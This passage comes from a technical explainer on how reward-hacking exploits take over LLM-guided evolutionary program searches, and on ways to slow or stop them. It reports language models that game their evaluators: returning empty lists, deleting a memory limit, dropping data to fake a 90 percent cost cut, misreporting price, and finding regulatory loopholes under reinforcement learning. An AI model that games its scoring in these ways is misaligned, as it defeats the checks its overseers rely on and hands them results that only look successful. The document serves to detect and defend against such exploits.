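Imitation and inheritance also differ in how well a copied exploit persists. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent and 32 percent respectively, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. In an evolving population, the copied exploit is part of a program's code, so the program's descendants can inherit it even if no later prompt shows the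 original.

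## What slows or stops a takeover

Some measures only delay a takeover. They lower the exploit's growth ratio or lengthen its path through the population, but the exploit keeps its top score. Other measures take that score away, so selection then works against the exploit. In the sorting example, a smaller tournament delays the empty-list program, while an evaluator that rejects empty lists stops it.

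Weakening selection is the easiest way to delay a takeover, but it gains only a few generations. In a population of 1,000, using tournaments of two instead of seven delays takeover by about eight generations, and breeding from the top 50 percent instead of the top 20 percent delays it by about six. In a steady-state algorithm with parent tournaments of two, deleting a random member instead of the worst delays it by about 11. Under all these settings, the exploit still multiplies by a roughly constant factor each generation while it is rare.

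### Grids and rings

Takeover is much slower when programs compete only with their neighbours. In a cellular algorithm, each program occupies a fixed cell, and only programs from nearby cells can replace it. An exploit therefore spreads only at the edge of the area it already fills.

Rudolph calculated how long this takes on a ring and on a line of cells, which he calls an array. Let p be the probability that a cell next to the exploit adopts it in one generation. Rudolph assumes that no cell ever gives up the best candidate for a worse one, so the exploit cannot die out. On a ring of n cells the exploit has two edges, and each advances p cells per generation on average, so

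takeover time ≈ n/(2p)

The exact formula subtracts at most half a generation. Suppose each of 1,000 cells holds a tournament between two different programs, drawn from the cell itself and its two neighbours. If one neighbour carries the exploit, that neighbour enters the tournament with probability 2/3, and the takeover lasts about 750 generations.

On a line, the exploit has to reach both ends, and the farther end usually decides how long that takes. From a random starting cell, the farther end is on average about three quarters of the line away. For an even number of cells, Rudolph's bounds are

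(3n − 2)/(4p) ≤ takeover time ≤ (4n − 3)/(4p)

With 1,000 cells and p = 2/3, this is between 1,124 and 1,499 generations.

Even if stronger selection raises p to its maximum of 1, the exploit still needs 500 generations to travel round the ring. Takeover on a ring or a wrap-around grid takes at least as many generations as the diameter, which is the largest number of steps between any two cells. Rudolph conjectured that takeover time depends more on the diameter than on the selection method. A square grid has a much smaller diameter than a ring with a similar number of cells. On a 32 by 32 wrap-around grid where each cell has four neighbours, no cell is more than 32 steps from another. The number of copies of the exploit on such a grid grows roughly with the square of time, because the edge gets longer as the area expands. In *Modeling Selection Intensity for Toroidal Cellular Evolutionary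 Algorithms*, Giacobini, Alba and colleagues derived equations for this growth that agree with their experiments.

### Islands and migration

In an island model, the delay depends mainly on how often the islands exchange programs. In *Growth Curves and Takeover Time in Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms*, Alba and Luque placed a single best candidate in one of eight islands with 512 members each. The islands formed a one-way ring, and each sent eight members to the next at regular intervals. They chose parents and migrants by tournaments of two, and a migrant entered an island only if it beat the worst member there. The table shows the average takeover time over 100 runs.

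| Generations between exchanges | Takeover time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34 |
| 4 | 42 |
| 8 | 62 |
| 16 | 118 |
| 64 | 454 |

The last island is seven hops from the first. With an exchange every 64 generations, the best candidate fills each island long before the next exchange. The seven hops take 7 × 64 = 448 generations, and the last island takes about six more to fill, for a total of 454. The same calculation matches the measured times for intervals of 16 and 8. With an exchange every generation it gives 13, but the measured time is 34, because the best candidate is still rare in its island when the first migrants leave and is often not among them.

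The number of migrants matters only when exchanges are frequent. Sending one migrant instead of eight lengthened the takeover from 34 to 51 generations with an exchange every generation, but only from 454 to 457 with an exchange every 64 generations.

The exploit's share of the whole population rises in steps and stays flat between exchanges, so a user who sees it pause at one eighth could easily conclude that the exploit has stopped spreading.

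Cantú-Paz (2001), in *Migration, Selection Pressure, and Superlinear Speedups*, found that migration also adds selection pressure if the algorithm chooses either the migrants or the members they replace by their scores. If random copies replace random members, an exploit gains as many places as it loses on average. But if copies of the best members replace the worst, even a single exploit is certain to be copied to another subpopulation, and no existing copy is deleted.

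The next table compares population structures for about 1,000 programs. The island row is for an exploit that appears just after an exchange, so it adds four hops of 20 generations to the ten generations that tournaments of two need to fill 200 places.

| Population structure | Generations until takeover |
|---|---|
| Fully mixed, tournaments of two | 12.8 |
| Wrap-around square grid, any selection rule | at least 32 |
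| Five islands of 200 in a one-way ring, exchange every 20 generations | about 90 |
| Ring of cells, tournaments of two | about 750 |
| Line of cells, tournaments of two | 1,124 to 1,499 |

These figures assume that the exploit arises only once. If one in 10,000 offspring rediscovers the loophole, an island of 200 programs finds it on its own about every 50 generations, so longer isolation helps little. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* used up to 12 islands, and the exploit still won. Islands are even less separate when the language model's prompts include programs from other islands.

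### What a delay costs

Good honest programs spread across a grid or a chain of islands as slowly as an exploit does. Simoncini, Collard and colleagues (2008), in *On the influence of selection operators on performances in cellular Genetic Algorithms*, measured the effect of weaker selection on a 20-by-20 grid. The test problem was assigning facilities to locations so that heavy traffic travels short distances. They weakened selection in two ways, by letting the worse of two tournament entrants win with a set probability and by making cells choose mostly from neighbours along one axis of the grid.

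In both cases the results improved as selection weakened, up to a threshold, and then got worse. The best settings had takeover times between 66 and 80 generations. Past the threshold, good solutions spread too slowly for the search to build on them. Honest search stalls in a similar way in a mixed population when selection pressure falls below a minimum. The best takeover time differed between the two methods on the same problem, so users cannot aim for one value.

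Methods that preserve diversity also only delay a takeover, because they keep some alternatives in the population without lowering the exploit's score. Dharna and colleagues describe a diversity-preserving search that learned to exploit its own scoring model.

### Sampling without inheritance

An exploit cannot spread if no candidate has a parent. In independent sampling, a language model writes every program from the task description alone. If one sample in 1,000 uses a loophole, the share stays near one in 1,000 no matter how long sampling continues. But the user still picks the highest-scoring program at the end, so a single exploit among thousands of samples can win.

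Oved and colleagues measured how giving up inheritance affects results. They compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, running each method 40 times per task for 200 iterations and using a pool of 8,000 samples per task. Earlier comparisons had allowed both sides the same number of programs, which favours evolution because its prompts contain the parent program and part of the archive. Each evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. With the same number of tokens, sampling gets nearly six times as many attempts.

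Under that rule, and with the exploits removed, evolution beat sampling by 5 percent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. The other three, where evolution won by 23 to 28 percent, all involved the Heilbronn problem, in which the task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good program keeps producing gains on this task, while a fresh attempt does almost as well on the others.

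The margin also depends on the model. The main comparison used gpt-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution outscored independent sampling by an average of 30 percent on three of the tasks, and by 53 to 59 percent on the data-transfer task CloudCast. The comparison also somewhat favours sampling, because its results had levelled off by the end of the budget while evolution's were still rising. On tasks with a small margin, independent sampling prevents takeover with little loss of score. On the Heilbronn problem, it would lower the score by about a fifth.

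### Rejecting invalid outputs

The most direct way to remove an exploit's advantage is to check that the output is valid before scoring it. If the sorting evaluator rejects any output that doesn't contain exactly the input's numbers, the empty-list program never becomes a parent.

Subtracting a penalty is less reliable. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may find programs that break a constraint and still score higher after the penalty. Suppose the sorting evaluator deducts 20 points from programs that lose numbers. The empty-list program then scores 80 against 70 for the honest programs, and under tournament selection it takes over as fast as before. A deduction of 31 points would put it just below them, but it would still lead with 69 earlier in the run, when the honest programs score only 50. The guide advises raising the penalty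 substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid whatever their score. That statement may influence which edits the model proposes, but only the evaluator can change the ranking.

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three evolutionary systems on ten problems in computer systems research. They recommend giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, because a failed program may contain a good idea. When they let the model repair failures, it turned a program that had hit a 600-second time limit into one that took 2.6 seconds and was the best of its run. Unlike an exploit, that program scored badly before it was repaired. An evaluator can handle both cases by ranking every invalid program below every valid one, while still giving higher scores to the more promising invalid ones.

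The audit by Oved and colleagues suggests that validity checks work well. In 22 of 120 runs on Prism, a task about scheduling requests to language models, the program with the highest raw score served only about 2 percent of the requests. A check on the success rate removed those programs. On the two geometry tasks, whose evaluators check every output, all 240 winning programs were valid. A check covers only the problems its author thought of, though. Two CloudCast winners passed the coverage check because they delivered all the data, but they misreported the price.

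Cheng and colleagues had to add such a rule during their work. One task was to balance the load of a language model across several processors. The model consisted of many specialised parts, called experts, and a program achieved an excellent balance by assigning zero weight to 97 percent of them. The researchers then required every expert to have at least one copy.

### Restricting edits and rechecking winners

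A language model can disable a rule if it is free to rewrite the code that contains it. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file instead of editing a marked part. On Prism, a rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. On CloudCast, where the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes, rewritten programs left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90 percent. These observations come from case studies, and the paper does not report how often each kind of editing led to an exploit.

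Restricting edits also restricts the search, since each child stays closer to its parent. Cheng and colleagues suggest removing any code that doesn't need to evolve, then starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

The system has to enforce the restriction. The cache-eviction exploit arose because the editing tool accepted an edit outside the marked block. Google Cloud advises comparing the code outside the block with the original, rejecting programs that call functions for inspecting or controlling the running system, and keeping the scoring code in a file the model cannot see. None of these measures stops the empty-list program, which changes only the sorting function it is meant to change.

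Google Cloud also recommends testing the winning programs on held-out data, which the search never used. This catches a program that has memorised the answers to the inputs used in the search. It doesn't catch a flaw in the scoring rule, because the empty-list program scores 100 on any list. The test comes after the experiment, when a takeover may already be complete. Running the test on the leading program every few generations would catch memorisation sooner, but each use makes the held-out data less independent of the search.

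### Patching the evaluator and restarting

Users who find an exploit usually patch the evaluator, but a narrow patch may only lead to the next exploit. Suppose the sorting evaluator starts rejecting empty lists. A program can then return a single number, which also has no neighbouring pairs, and score 100. If the evaluator then requires the output to have the right length, a program can return 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever the input. Each of these exploits can take over in about 13 generations. Requiring the output to contain exactly the input's numbers closes all three loopholes, because only a sorted list can then score 100.

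In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) patched loopholes one after another on a larger scale. They simulated 72 systems of rules, including airline ticket conditions and drug patent law, and used reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose plans that scored well under them. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, and later plans that broke the rule earned nothing. The method trains a single model instead of breeding a population, so it provides no takeover times.

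Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments, and the model found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each. The patches had some effect, as scores mostly peaked early and then declined, and in four of the five environments no plan passed the rules in the last iteration. But new loopholes kept accumulating, and later plans often used the same underlying trick, reworded to fit the new rules. The researchers explain that many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism available.

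Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

Liu and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search on the 32 environments based on real regulations. It found strategies matching 53 percent of the amendments that regulators had actually made, while reinforcement learning matched 61 percent. Many of the evolved strategies stopped working soon after patches began to accumulate, and those from reinforcement learning lasted much longer. Evolved exploits may therefore be easier to patch, though this is a single comparison.

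After patching the evaluator, users also need to rescore the stored programs, because many systems score each program once and keep the result. Without rescoring, an old empty-list program would keep its 100 points and continue to win tournaments. In a MAP-Elites archive, it would also keep every legitimate program with a lower score out of its cell.

Rescoring a population after a takeover leaves little to build on. The sorting code has had time to decay, and each program may be one small edit away from the next exploit, such as returning a single number. Restarting from a copy saved before the exploit appeared is better, but possible only if the system saves copies regularly. The record of best scores usually shows which copy to use. In the cache study, the researchers changed the evaluator to require the permitted number of tokens. For the study's long run, they discarded the exploit that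 had won at iteration 1264 and reported the honest program saved at iteration 1073 instead.

### What to log

The mean score is a poor early warning of a takeover. After six generations with tournaments of two, the takeover is nearly halfway complete, but the empty-list program has raised the mean by only 1.9 points. Legitimate progress could easily explain a rise of that size.

The best score jumps as soon as a program finds a loophole. Honest breakthroughs also cause jumps, so a jump alone doesn't prove there is a loophole, but checking it means reading only one program. A score at or near a known ceiling, like those of the winning cache programs, is stronger evidence. Evaluation time is another clue. Google Cloud suggests that a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded its answer, and a time check would also flag the empty-list program.

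An exploit with a small lead sets off none of these alarms. If it scores 71 while the honest programs score 70, both the best score and the mean rise by at most one point. Its lineage still grows at full speed under tournament selection, so the log should record each program's parent. The user can then see what share of the population descends from each recent program. After six generations an exploit has about 60 descendants on average, while the largest of 1,000 lineages of that age would have about 25 without selection. A fast-growing lineage may also be honest, but its growth shows the user which program to inspect.

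The number of surviving lineages is a slower signal of a takeover because drift also reduces it. By the same kind of calculation, about 160 of 1,000 lineages would survive ten generations of drift alone. About 115 would survive ten generations of the takeover, when the exploit already fills 64 percent of the population. The count falls sharply only in the last few generations of the takeover.

Family trees also don't show when a model copied an exploit from an example in its prompt, so the log should list the programs included in each prompt. The most useful entry is a direct measure of whether the program did the task, such as the share of the input's numbers that appear in the output. Oved and colleagues had to rerun many programs to find out how much of the task each had completed, and they conclude that storing this coverage number for each candidate during the search would have made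 all the reruns unnecessary.
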